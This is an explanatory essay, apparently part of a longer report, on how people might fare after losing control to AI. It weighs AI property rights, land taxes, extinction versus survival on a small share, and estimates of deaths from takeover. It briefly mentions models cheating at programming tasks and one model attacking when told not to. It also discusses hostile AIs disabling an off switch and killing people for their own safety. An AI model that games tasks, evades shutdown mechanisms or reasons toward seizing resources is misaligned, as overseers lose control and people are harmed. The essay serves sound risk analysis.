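At 1,667 deals, each side would have to be 99.9% sure that the other won't attack. At 2,000 deals that falls to 50%, and if trade is worth 10,000 it falls to about 17%. So trade has to be worth much more than an attack before it makes a nervous side feel safe. This is why Salib and Goldstein want to grant the rights early. People could exploit AIs that are still weak, so choosing to pay them would be a costly and therefore believable sign of good intentions.

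The model also leaves out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more deals before trade came out ahead, but that is true only if the discount is very small. If each deal is worth a fraction d less than the one before, all future deals together are worth at most 3 ÷ d, however long the trading lasts. That total exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%, which with one deal a day is a discount of about 20% a year. A chance of more than about 20% a year that trade will end would also keep the total below 5,000, and AIs might well put the chance that high if they expected people to have nothing left to sell within a few years.

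Salib and Goldstein also point to evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but all the people involved were roughly equal in ability, and each group had something the other wanted.

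### What people could still sell

Salib and Goldstein expect AIs eventually to do every job more efficiently than people, but think AIs could still trade with people because of comparative advantage. Suppose a tax lawyer earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour and charges $300. The lawyer should still hire the accountant, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers so that it could use all its computing power for mathematics.

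These rights protect people only if AIs are short of something people don't use. An AI that is short of chips can save chips by hiring people to do some of its work, but if it is short of energy, people are a burden because they need energy too. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would do better to take the world's power supply and let people starve. They hope that very capable AIs would get around the shortage, for example by building fusion reactors.

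They also suggest that this trade could make people immensely wealthy, which is much less certain. Comparative advantage means that hiring people makes sense at some wage, but it doesn't guarantee that people can live on that wage, any more than it did for working horses.

AIs might still prefer peace because war is expensive. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect 40% from fighting, so the AIs would accept any deal that gave them more than that, and people could keep up to 60%. The same arithmetic gives much smaller shares as AIs become stronger:

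| AIs' chance of winning | Resources the war would destroy | Most that AIs would leave people to avoid it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 95% | 20% | 24% |
| 99% | 5% | 6% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 1% |

People could make war more damaging to AIs. Salib and Goldstein mention an imperfect off switch, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. AIs need those chips much more than people do. But hostile AIs would presumably try to disable such a system first, and it could start a war if it went off by accident.

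### The fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that AIs that owned property would have the same reason to leave people's property alone as the other 49 states have to leave Alaska's alone. Apart from federal property, everything in Alaska is worth about $1 trillion. The other states have enough votes to change the constitution and take it, and Alaska could not fight them off. Assadi thinks goodwill is part of what stops them, but the main reason is that if they took it, everybody else would wonder whose property was next and would stop working and investing. This argument would still work if people had nothing to sell and lived entirely on what they owned.

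The main historical example is Russia, where the Bolsheviks seized industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. Assadi told the podcast AXRP that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. War caused some of the decline, but a bigger weakness of the comparison is that the Bolsheviks took property from people who were running factories and growing food. When Japan's government no longer needed the samurai's services, it took most of their income, and the economy did not collapse.

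AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, makes a similar objection, that AIs could protect everyone who does useful work and abandon everyone who doesn't. Assadi replies that there will be many generations of AIs, and that the weaker ones will expect to become useless too. If constant upgrades could keep AIs useful, Assadi asks, why couldn't people be upgraded as well? Filan thinks upgrading people would be harder because the human brain didn't evolve to be upgraded, while engineers can design AIs for it.

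Assadi and Filan also discuss a world in which the best AIs will never be obsolete and do 60% of the work, while lesser AIs do the rest. Assadi suggests that if the best AIs robbed people, the lesser ones might strike or demand higher wages. Filan answers that the best AIs could seize the lesser ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi replies that the lesser AIs could wreck those computers first, and that any economy will need small, cheap models for simple jobs. Filan's point about copying seems stronger. Being able to run more copies of themselves on seized computers gives AIs a motive for robbing one another that human neighbours don't have, so the peace among AIs that is supposed to protect people might not hold.

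### Other rules that AIs could settle on

Assadi describes secure property as a focal point, an arrangement that everyone settles on because everyone expects the others to. AIs might settle on a different one, such as property rights only for a single superintelligence, only for those with superhuman skill at coordinating, or only for AIs.

The first would require one AI to get far ahead of all the others, which could happen if AIs improved their own software faster and faster. Davidson and a co-author model this with a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, progress keeps accelerating. At the start of 2026, Assadi thought r had recently been about as likely to be above 1 as below it, but expected a shortage of chips and fresh data to slow things down, and so put the chance of such an explosion in software progress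 at 5–10%. The more likely an explosion is, the less AI property rights can be expected to protect people.

Assadi doubts that AIs will coordinate perfectly. Even rational parties fail to reach deals when they hide their strength or can't bind their future selves. Two AIs could jointly build a third to enforce their agreement, but one might secretly build in a back door. A large gap in skill need not lead to robbery either. Amazon, for example, is far better organised than someone selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't rob them.

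The Amazon comparison assumes that the stronger party answers to courts and police it doesn't control. Amazon does, and the ice-cream seller can vote for the politicians who oversee those institutions. People would no longer have these protections after a loss of control, because the stronger party would run the courts.

As for the third, Assadi sees no reason why a conflict should divide humans from AIs when mixed alliances are just as possible. But denying AIs rights could create that division. In Haiti, for example, after enslaved people won their freedom, the new ruler ordered the killing of all the French there in 1804. Assadi also argues that conquerors have seldom taken everything, except where two societies had no shared law and a huge gap in technology.

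AIs may still benefit from taking much of what people own. Assadi told AXRP that President Jefferson's plan for Indigenous nations was economically rational, though not necessarily just. The plan would have pushed them into selling most of their land, perhaps 90%, in return for help with modern farming. If AIs reasoned the same way, fear of setting a precedent might stop them from taking everything but still leave people with very little.

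### Paying AIs, and a reason to align them

Assadi expects property rights to make companies try harder to align their AIs. If an AI can keep its wages, the company recovers the cost of training it only if the AI chooses to pay, so the company would have to build an AI that wanted to pay.

On AXRP, Filan objects that a company able to do this could probably make its AIs want anything, so nobody would need the protection of AI property rights. Assadi gives two answers. If alignment turns out to be hard, companies couldn't make money from their AIs and would stop building them, so the law would pause development only when a pause is needed. And even if the first AIs are easy to align, their successors may drift away from what people want, and property rights would already be in place by then. Assadi would also accept a compromise in which the company keeps part of an AI's earnings.

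The pause is attractive, but it would work only if every important country had the same law. Patel, who co-wrote *Capital in the 22nd Century*, worries about a similar problem in an essay that urges people to give AIs a stake in the future. If the big democracies make AI too hard to use, explosive growth could happen in a lawless place with hardly any taxes, and everyone else would lose influence over it.

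He therefore wants AIs to find living under existing laws easier than leaving. They might put up with moderate taxes, as workers put up with paying for pensions, but not with a 99% tax or a ban on working. He also wants people to honour their contracts with AIs and not to enslave or torture them. The alternative, in his view, is to make every AI for the rest of time love humanity enough to hand over its wealth. Peru would seek a deal with China based on rewards and penalties rather than try to make each Chinese leader love it.

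Patel thinks people start from a strong position because they own the computers, factories and money, and early AIs will still need human physical labour. An AI company could in theory build its own civilisation in the desert, but it would grow faster by leasing car factories from people. So Patel expects AIs that stay within the legal system to outcompete those that leave.

This is convincing about the early years, but all of these advantages are temporary, and the deal has to outlast them. Patel points out that institutions can adapt to very different conditions, since a government designed in the eighteenth century still governs Apple. As one reader replied, Apple belongs to an economy that runs on human labour, and the government that regulates it depends on the people who do that work.

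### Does property rest on force?

Some critics think these proposals rest on a mistaken view of property. A title to a house is an entry in a government database, and it has an effect only because someone with enough force upholds it. A superintelligence would have more force than anyone. If a chief executive had a superintelligence that obeyed only him and the board voted to dismiss him, he would be unlikely to resign just because the company's rules required it. A superintelligence with its own aims would have even less reason to give up the universe to people because they held legal title to it. It might not need to break the law, because it could persuade people to sign their property away.

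The critics accept that if there were many AIs, the AIs might respect one another's property, much as countries keep treaties because war would be worse for them. But they see no reason why the AIs would respect people's property too. This is a better objection than the one about force. If the AIs were similar in strength, none could enforce its claims alone, so each would need the others to accept some set of rules. Those rules could easily leave people out, unless AIs found it hard to rob people without alarming one another.

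A different reply relies on training instead of self-interest. AI companies train their models to follow a specification, a document that sets out how a model should behave, and some publish it. One defender of this view expects future specifications, like today's, to tell models to serve users well, obey national law, and defer to a corporate board, perhaps with government members. Companies may have little time to change this method between building AI that works like a good remote employee and building superintelligence. If the training succeeds, governments could ask lawful AIs how to get through the transition safely, and money and property might carry over because nobody had time to replace them. The defender considers this one possible future among many and agrees that nobody would get anything if AI were misaligned.

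A chief executive who wanted to change the specification in his own favour would have to get past his alignment staff, the shareholders and the government. Critics answer that he could appoint loyal staff, or that the company as a whole might put its own interests first. They add that today's specifications are written for chatbots and give little guidance on how a superintelligence should use its power. Training models on them is also unreliable, since models still cheat at programming tasks. Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even when explicitly told not to, and a system that could overthrow a government would need to be more reliable than that.

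If the training worked, people would not really have lost control, since they could still change the laws that the AIs obeyed. The reply is therefore a reason to think that people might never lose control, but it gives little reason to expect that institutions would still protect them if they did.

### Taxing people out of existence

AIs could also leave everyone's property titles in place and still tax people until they could not afford to live. Suppose 8 trillion AIs do all the work, 8 billion people do none, and both groups can vote. The AIs might vote for higher and higher taxes on land, or even on matter, because they could make better use of these resources than people could.

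A land tax can take nearly everything without confiscating anything. If the rent stays the same, the price of land is roughly:

price = yearly rent ÷ (investors' required return + yearly tax rate)

An untaxed plot of land that earns $5,000 a year is worth $100,000 to investors who want a 5% return. A yearly tax of 45% of the plot's price would cut that price to $10,000. The owner would keep the title but lose nine-tenths of the value, and couldn't avoid the loss by selling, because any buyer would have to pay the same tax. AIs that owned land would pay it too, but they could get their money back if the government spent it on things they wanted, such as power stations.

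Such a tax need not frighten other owners much. Investors kept trusting British property law when death duties rose to 80% on the largest estates. The general rules that helped protect landowners from confiscation did not protect them from taxes, and they might not protect people from taxes either.

One reply is that any group of AIs that took people's property would set a precedent that others could use against it. If power keeps shifting and nobody knows who will be weak next, cautious owners will want firm limits on what a majority can take. Modern states leave the Amish alone, though this religious community rejects much modern technology and has little power. But this reply depends on AIs being cautious, unsure of their future position and reliant on specialised partners, and nobody knows whether they will be.

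Salib and Goldstein consider the opposite danger, that human governments might tax AIs so heavily that the AIs' rights became worthless. They think this unlikely even if AIs can't vote. Few governments tax foreign companies or immigrants that heavily, because they would lose the benefits of trade. After losing control to AI, people would lack real political power, and by the same reasoning they would be safe only while they had something to trade.

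People could try to write a tax exemption for every human's home into the constitution while they still controlled it. The exemption would cost AIs little in a very rich economy. But it would also make people a separate class with a privilege nobody else had. The samurai's stipends were so easy to cancel because the samurai were in that position.

### When AI property rights would protect people

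Property rights for AIs would protect people best in a world of many AIs, none strong enough to win alone, because each would need rules to restrain the others. It would also have to be hard for AIs to single people out. If people and AIs held shares in the same funds, for example, nobody could raid those funds without robbing AIs too. And taking people's property would have to hurt the AIs that did it, through damage, lost trade or frightened partners. An AI far ahead of its rivals would avoid most of this harm, and Assadi told AXRP that property rights are not much of a solution in that case.

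The AIs would also need to have lasting goals that money could help them achieve, and not be strongly hostile to people. For this reason, Assadi would not give property rights to Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's current model at the time of the interview.

Rights could also make AIs more dangerous, since AIs could spend their earnings on weapons, influence or research to improve themselves. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. They would also require AIs to record how they use computing power, and would deny them general rights to privacy and to copy themselves. People could enforce these rules by fining AIs that own property while people still ran the courts, but after a loss of control, enforcement would be up to the AIs themselves.

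Salib and Goldstein admit that rights might only postpone a war until AIs were strong enough to win it easily. They still expect rights to lower the risk overall, because in their model AIs without rights attack as soon as they can. That conclusion depends heavily on the first table. If AIs without rights would have kept obeying, giving them property would needlessly create a rival to people.

Giving AIs these rights would also speed up the transfer of wealth to them, because savings from wages would give them the starting share that Davidson assumes they never get. Assadi accepts this and told AXRP that AIs will probably end up controlling most property whatever people decide. Assadi put the chance of something like human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5–10% with AI property rights and perhaps twice that without them. These figures are guesses, but even if they are right, people would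 give up wealth sooner to remove about half the danger.

The timing is also difficult. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights as soon as AIs can use them to their own advantage, before they become dangerous. At that point, nobody may know whether alignment will work, and so whether people need this protection. Waiting would provide better evidence, but by then AIs might be strong enough to demand the rights, and granting them would no longer show much goodwill.

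## Extinction, dystopia or survival on a small share

Suppose none of these protections lasts. AIs run every important institution, nobody can correct them, and no law or bargain gives them a reason to look after people. People might then die out, or they might survive for a very long time. Much depends on what AIs want from people and on how much AIs would lose by leaving them alone.

### Four outcomes

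| Outcome | How people live | What AIs do with most resources | Existential catastrophe? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | Nobody is left | Pursue their own aims | Yes |
| Survival in misery | In hunger, captivity or fear | Pursue their own aims | Yes, if people can never escape it |
| Comfortable survival without a say | Well, on a small share | Pursue their own aims | Disputed |
| Good lives under AI rule | Well, with room to grow | Pursue what people value | Probably not, unless self-government is essential |

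The last column uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential (*The Precipice*, 2020). Writers disagree about whether comfortable survival would count as one because they measure that potential differently.

Nesov, who expects this outcome, counts about 4 billion galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach. If AIs left people a thousandth of them, there would be about 50 million stars for each person alive today, assuming 100 billion stars per galaxy. Someone concerned with whether people would live well may see no catastrophe in this, even though people would have lost 99.9% of the possible future.

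Nesov thinks life on even a tiny share could be about as good as physics allows, since AIs that had decided to keep people would have little reason to do it badly. But people's minds could never grow to match those of the AIs in charge, and in the very distant future people would run out of energy sooner. He argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that humanity doesn't need to accept this, because it could wait 1,000 years before building superintelligence and lose almost nothing. The expansion of the universe puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe out of range each year, so waiting 1,000 years would lose about one five-millionth of it.

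Citing Ord, Kulveit and colleagues call even a prosperous disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential, because people could no longer direct resources towards ends they had chosen. By that reasoning, AI rule might be a catastrophe even if people lived good lives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise defines permanent disempowerment as a lasting loss of influence over civilisation's course, however well people live. But if AIs filled the galaxies with things people value, that would arguably fulfil most of humanity's potential, even though people would not be in charge.

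It therefore helps to ask what people mean when they predict an existential catastrophe. Two people could both put the chance at 80% even if one expects everybody to die and the other expects everybody to be rich.

### From neglect to extinction

The route to extinction would start with what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, in which AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. A mild version of this bidding already happens in the United States, where solar developers often pay several times as much for farmland as a crop tenant would. Solar farms take up little land because people need only a limited amount of electricity, but an economy of AIs might have no limit on how much it needs.

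Supply chains that meet people's basic needs could also disappear. As people's share of spending shrinks, fewer companies find it worthwhile to make fertiliser, tractor parts or water pipes for them. Kulveit and colleagues expect goods that take a lot of land or energy to become expensive, and some of them later to become unavailable. They expect anything that mainly takes thought to stay cheap, so people could have endless entertainment and mood-lifting drugs but too little food.

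This explains mass poverty and perhaps mass death better than it explains extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that anyone who predicts extinction must also explain why scattered populations could not adapt. About 2 billion people live on small farms, and many of them eat what they grow. If supply chains failed, cities would starve first, while some farmers would probably survive. For everyone to die, AIs would also have to take the land or make the planet uninhabitable. Whether they would depends partly on what they would gain.

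### What it would cost to leave Earth alone

A very advanced civilisation might surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere. To spare Earth, it would have to leave a gap that let sunlight through. The share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth is:

share = (Earth's radius ÷ twice its distance from the Sun)²

Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, given its radius of 6,371 km and its distance from the Sun of about 149.6 million km. The same share of a $170 billion fortune would be $77.

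People could survive on much less than that. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts, less than a twentieth of the energy people use now. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt points out that an AI with only a slight wish to keep people alive might therefore boil the oceans and house everyone in shelters. It could save even more energy by scanning people's brains and running the copies on computers. Greenblatt counts this as death unless the person agrees to it or would accept it on reflection.

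The early decades look very different, because industry would begin on Earth, where the mines and factories are. People use about 19 trillion watts, and sunlight reaches Earth at about 174,000 trillion watts, some 9,100 times as much. At a steady growth rate g, the time until industry uses as much energy as Earth receives is:

years = ln(9,100) ÷ ln(1 + g)

| Yearly growth in energy use | Years to match the sunlight reaching Earth | Years to match the Sun's whole output |
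| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% (close to recent growth) | 460 | 1,547 |
| 10% | 96 | 321 |
| 30% | 35 | 117 |
| 100% | 13 | 44 |

No large economy has sustained energy growth of 30% a year for decades, but one in which robots build more robots might. The starting figure for energy use hardly matters, because if people used 10% more energy today than these figures assume, the 35 years would shrink by less than five months.

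Trouble would begin well before year 35 if the energy came from nuclear reactors, since they add heat that Earth would not otherwise receive. Industry at 64 times today's scale would give off about 1% as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun, enough to warm the planet by roughly 2°C. Growing at 30% a year, industry would reach that scale in 16 years. Nine years later the extra heat would be ten times greater, and much of the planet would probably be too hot for people to live in the open.

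Solar power would compete with people for space instead. Cropland covers about 3% of Earth's surface, so AIs that had covered the rest of the planet with solar panels could gain about 3% more energy by taking the fields. That is a smaller share than rich countries spend on pensions, but it is about 70 million times the share that a civilisation using the whole Sun would give up to spare all of Earth. If industry could expand into space without slowing down, its energy supply would grow from equalling all the sunlight that reaches Earth to 100 times that amount in about 18 years.

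At 30% growth, sparing people would thus cost a noticeable amount from roughly year 16 to year 50. Faster growth or an early move into space would shorten that period.

Greenblatt thinks that even in this period, keeping people alive would set the AIs back very little in the long run. He guesses it would delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year, so the AIs would lose well under a billionth of what they could eventually reach. This is persuasive for a single AI with no rivals and no need to hurry. But if AIs are racing one another, a month's delay could decide which of them gets nearly everything, and they might go to war over 3% more energy.

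### Why AIs might not pay even a small cost

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares think that AIs would not spare people even if doing so took only a small share of their resources. In Yudkowsky's analogy, which a commenter on Nesov's essay repeats, a man with $170 billion could give away the equivalent share, $77, without noticing, yet strangers who ask for it do not get it. Being able to afford something is indeed no reason to buy it. But the man could give away $77 only about 2.2 billion times before he ran out of money, so he has to turn most people down. Nesov similarly replies that there is only one humanity, and that it would be far more conspicuous to AIs than one stranger among billions is to a billionaire.

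Soares argues in more detail in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no interest in people could use both the Sun and the living things on Earth, so it would not have to choose between them. He recalls that burning the living matter on a square metre of the Earth's surface yields about ten times as much energy as that area receives from the Sun in a day. That is roughly correct for land, but it also means an AI would gain little, since all the plants on land hold only about as much energy as the land receives from the Sun in a week.

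Soares argues more convincingly that an AI might kill people for its own safety, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and killing them might be easier than watching them forever. A commenter answers that AIs could assign each person several superintelligent guards, which would use little energy compared with the person's own body. That answer works for an AI that has already taken control. Early on, when guards are scarce and people still run data centres, killing people could look safer than guarding them.

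Soares also doubts that people could remain useful as trading partners, because an AI that knew how to turn a person's atoms into a better trading partner would do that instead. His argument is a reply to the claim that people will always have something to sell, but it assumes technology far beyond today's.

Soares accepts that an AI that cared about people would spare them, so the dispute is over whether AIs would care even slightly. He and Yudkowsky call caring about people in the right way a narrow target in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But he expects such an AI to build an improved version of humanity rather than keep the original, much as people trying to preserve nature might redesign it so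 that animals no longer suffered.

Soares does not claim to be sure that everyone would die. He told his critics that people might get a small future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, but that this hardly matters compared with losing the rest of the universe. A commenter objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about distant galaxies, so telling them that death is nearly certain would mislead them if it is not. That seems right, and it is another reason to treat extinction and comfortable survival as separate outcomes.

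### How much is a billionth of everything?

Paul Christiano replied to Soares that sparing people would cost an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Human societies spend far more than that on aims such as protecting nature and respecting gods that few people still believe in. Christiano thinks most minds have untidy preferences, and that an AI could easily end up caring this much about the civilisation that created it.

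However, a tiny share of an enormous total is still large. With 4 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, a trillionth of the total is 400 million stars. An AI might care a little about people but more about 400 million stars.

An example from a commenter on Greenblatt's notes shows the difficulty, though he offers it as a case where people survive. The AI loses one point for every person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses. It would lose 8 billion points by killing 8 billion people, so it would give up at most 8 million stars to avoid doing so. As the commenter says, that is more than the solar system is worth to it. But the reachable universe shrinks by one part in 5 billion a year, so the AI would lose slightly more than 8 million stars if it delayed by an hour, and it would let everyone die if saving them took that long.

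Christiano's argument therefore works best for AIs that value each extra galaxy less than the one before, and so would trade a few stars for something else once they had a billion galaxies. Human wants are mostly like this. An AI trained on human writing might have similar wants, but if its main aim had no natural limit, slight concern for people might not be enough to protect them.

### Estimates of how many people would die

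Christiano thinks an AI takeover has something like a 50% chance of killing billions of people. He considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for extinction, because an AI at war may need to build quickly or seize resources from people to win. Weak AIs might also kill many people while taking over, since they could not be sure of winning otherwise. Other AIs might kill people because they are impatient, dislike people or want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre. He thinks each of these is more likely than Soares's case, in which an AI indifferent to people kills them for their resources.

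Greenblatt breaks his estimate down by cause. For every figure, he assumes that misaligned AIs have already taken over, and he counts extinction only if it happens within 300 years.

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die | 15% |
| AIs that want to kill or drastically alter people | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
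| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | about 25% of people on average | 5% |
| All causes | about 50% of people on average | about 25% |

The first row comes from a calculation. He puts the chance that AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at about 85%. He gives a 15–20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, for instance because AIs were impatient or locked in a race. Using 15%, the chance that AIs have such a motive and that it is enough is 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%, which leaves 28%. He lowers the 28% to 25% because some AIs might not want to expand quickly.

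The result depends most on the 85% figure, which is little more than an intuition. It includes the possibility that someone else, such as an alien civilisation the AI meets later, gives the AI something in return for keeping people alive. The commenter with the example about stars puts the chance of even slight care at no more than 10–15%, mostly because of aliens. With 12% instead of 85%, the chance that people lack protection from industrial expansion rises from 28% to 90%. Greenblatt and Soares could therefore agree about almost everything else and still expect opposite outcomes.

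Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative. They are still more useful than a single number, because a reader who disagrees with one step can change it and see how that affects the result.

His estimates also need adjusting for gradual disempowerment, since he defines takeover as AIs seizing power rather than acquiring it through trade. If institutions gradually stopped serving people, nobody would need to kill anyone to gain control, so most of the third row would no longer apply. But many competing AIs would still be running the economy, and competition is one of his main reasons for thinking that slight concern for people might not protect them. A gradual loss of control would probably kill fewer people at the start but might leave the survivors in more danger later.

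### When a superintelligence gains by sparing people

People might also survive because an AI wanted something they produce. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it.

If people can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by letting the thief go, the AI does better to buy than to steal. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, then removes people's advantages one at a time.

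In his next case the AI is too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals, and people can move part of their production to a rival's territory. If the AI steals everything, people leave and it gets less in future. If it takes only a moderate amount, they stay. A third case removes the rivals as well, so people are trapped. The AI still has a reason for restraint, because people who lose everything have no incentive to keep producing. It does better to tax them, much as a secure dictator does better to leave his subjects something to work for. The condition for restraint is the same in both cases:

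δ ≥ (S − T) ÷ (S − s)

S is what the AI gets in the first year if it steals everything, s is what it gets in each later year after doing so, and T is what it gets every year if it takes only part. The discount factor δ is the value the AI puts on a unit of zinc next year as a fraction of a unit today, so a more patient AI has a higher δ. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI will hold back as long as δ is at least 0.67. Most people are more patient than that about money, and Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient because, with backups, it would have no natural lifespan.

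In his bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People then produce just enough for themselves, which leaves nothing worth stealing. The AI can either pay them in advance to produce more or ignore them. It will pay them if its discount factor over the wait for delivery is at least I ÷ E, where I is what it gets by ignoring people and E is what it gets from trade. If ignoring them is worth 30 and trade is worth 40, the factor must be at least 0.75.

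Thompson concludes that the worst outcome is possible only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. He therefore warns against designing AIs to care only about the short term, a design some safety researchers favour because such AIs have less reason to seek power. Greenblatt agrees that impatient AIs would be worse for people after a takeover, but notes that they would also be less interested in taking over and more willing to accept a deal.

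The model's weak point is its assumption that the AI cannot replace people. Thompson relies on comparative advantage here, as Salib and Goldstein do. But a superintelligence could build simple machines to make the zinc, and give them the land and energy that people were using.

Suppose that machines would yield 50 units a year, compared with the 40 that the AI gets by taxing people, and that clearing people out would cost 200 units once. Replacing them is worthwhile if:

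(50 − 40) ÷ (1 − δ) > 200

This holds whenever δ is above 0.95. Only a patient AI would remove people, so the patience that protects them in Thompson's model would endanger them here. His results are most relevant to the early years, while machines still cannot do everything more cheaply than people can.

Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a by-product, for example by polluting. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop, and that the worse the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But it is hard to see what they could pay with, because an AI that would accept a bribe wants something people have and so isn't self-sufficient.

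In this model, people whom the AI still needed might survive but live badly, as farm animals do. Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave people, but thinks self-interest would keep it from pointless cruelty, because healthy and educated slaves produce more. But Caribbean sugar planters owned their workers for life and still often worked them to death, because they could buy more from Africa. An AI that could breed or build replacements would have even less reason to look after the people it had.

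## What uncertainty about the far future does to the argument

Every estimate of how AIs would treat people after a loss of control is a guess about a world nobody has seen. Some people think this is a reason to worry less, a view that the economist Tyler Cowen and the essayist Scott Alexander debated in March 2023.

### Cowen and Alexander

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) argues that nobody can predict the long-term effects of a radical new technology. Nobody who saw the first printing presses knew that they would help bring about both the scientific revolution and the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, including the one in which AI kills everyone. He also thinks that long discussions about the future make people too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how a society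 could be destroyed than how it holds together.

Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that it is a fallacy to conclude that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. If astronomers saw an alien starship 100 miles long heading for Earth, our uncertainty about what it would do would hardly be a reason to relax.

Cowen called this a gross misrepresentation in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He complained that Alexander had ignored Knightian uncertainty, the economist Frank Knight's idea that people sometimes can't put odds on what might happen. Cowen also said Alexander had ignored his practical point that AI is coming anyway. He argued that the unusually stable period most Americans grew up in is ending with or without AI, so nobody can choose to stay in it, and that an American pause would mainly help China.

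Alexander has the better argument about prediction. A story in which a particular AI releases a particular virus in 2041 is very unlikely, but extinction is not that specific, because it covers every story that ends with everyone dead. Cowen also makes his own forecast about this unpredictable future, since in the same essay he expects the good that AI does to outweigh the bad considerably. His practical point is stronger because it concerns what people can choose, and it would matter even if the danger were large.

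### Vinge's wall across the future

The idea that prediction must fail at some point is much older. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival a singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded". He thought science fiction writers had noticed the problem first. When they tried to write realistic stories about future technology, they felt "an opaque wall across the future".

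Vinge still made predictions. He listed human extinction as one possibility, and mentioned the engineer Eric Drexler's remark that governments might decide they no longer needed citizens. This is the pessimist's point about need, made three decades before *Gradual Disempowerment*. Vinge thought there might be worse fates than extinction, and suggested thinking about how people treat animals. He was most confident about competition, arguing that a country that banned advanced automation would only ensure that someone else got it first.

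Vinge thought people could foresee some of the incentives but not the details. Similarly, a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can't predict the moves but can safely predict the result, knowing that the grandmaster wants to win. Pessimists and their critics disagree about whether AIs would be people's opponents at all, and understanding incentives better won't settle that without some idea of what AIs want.

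If the far future were completely unpredictable, neither the pessimists' examples of oil states and samurai nor the optimists' example of pensioners would be evidence about it. Nobody could then justify a 95% forecast in either direction, so this kind of uncertainty counts equally against confident pessimism and confident optimism.

### Counting possible futures

Alexander suggests that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance. But the chance of extinction then depends on how we phrase the question, even if we learn nothing new about AI. "Will people survive?" has two answers, so extinction gets 50%. If we instead list extinction, survival in misery, comfortable survival without a say, and good lives under AI rule, extinction gets 25%. If we then split extinction into death by war, hunger, heat and deliberate killing, the list has seven items and extinction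 gets four of them, or 57%.

Alexander uses the same point against Cowen. Someone could list 100 things the aliens might do, only one of which is to kill everybody, but this would not make the chance of that outcome 1%.

Some pessimists instead count the possible arrangements of matter on Earth. People can live only within a narrow range of temperatures, with the right air and enough food, and almost none of the possible arrangements meet those conditions. These pessimists conclude that if nobody is steering towards the few that do, the future will probably have no people in it. But things tend to stay as they are until something changes them. Almost none of the ways to arrange the atoms in a kitchen include a working kettle, yet the kettle will probably still be there tomorrow. The pessimist needs to name something that would change the Earth a great deal without regard for people. An AI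 economy that kept growing might do that, but the argument would then depend on claims about that economy rather than on our ignorance of the future.

History doesn't offer a neutral starting point either. Alexander imagines one person who says that there have been about 100 major inventions since farming began and none has killed humanity. Another says that a more intelligent species has replaced its ancestors about a dozen times, and wiped them out every time. A standard formula for estimating a chance from a short record is:

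chance = (times it happened + 1) ÷ (times it could have happened + 2)

The record of inventions gives 1 ÷ 102, or about 1%, and the record of species gives 13 ÷ 14, or about 93%. Neither record is good evidence, because nobody would be alive to count an invention that had killed everyone, and fossils don't show that each new species wiped out the one before. For example, *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* seem to have lived in the same part of Africa for hundreds of thousands of years. Alexander concludes that choosing between such records takes as much argument as any other way of thinking about the question.

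### Random goals and trained goals

A more careful version of the pessimist's argument is based on the range of goals an AI could have. Most conceivable goals have nothing to do with people, so an AI with a goal picked at random would have no reason to keep anyone alive. But developers train AIs towards particular goals, largely on human writing, and the goals the AIs end up with will differ from the intended ones by an amount nobody can yet measure.

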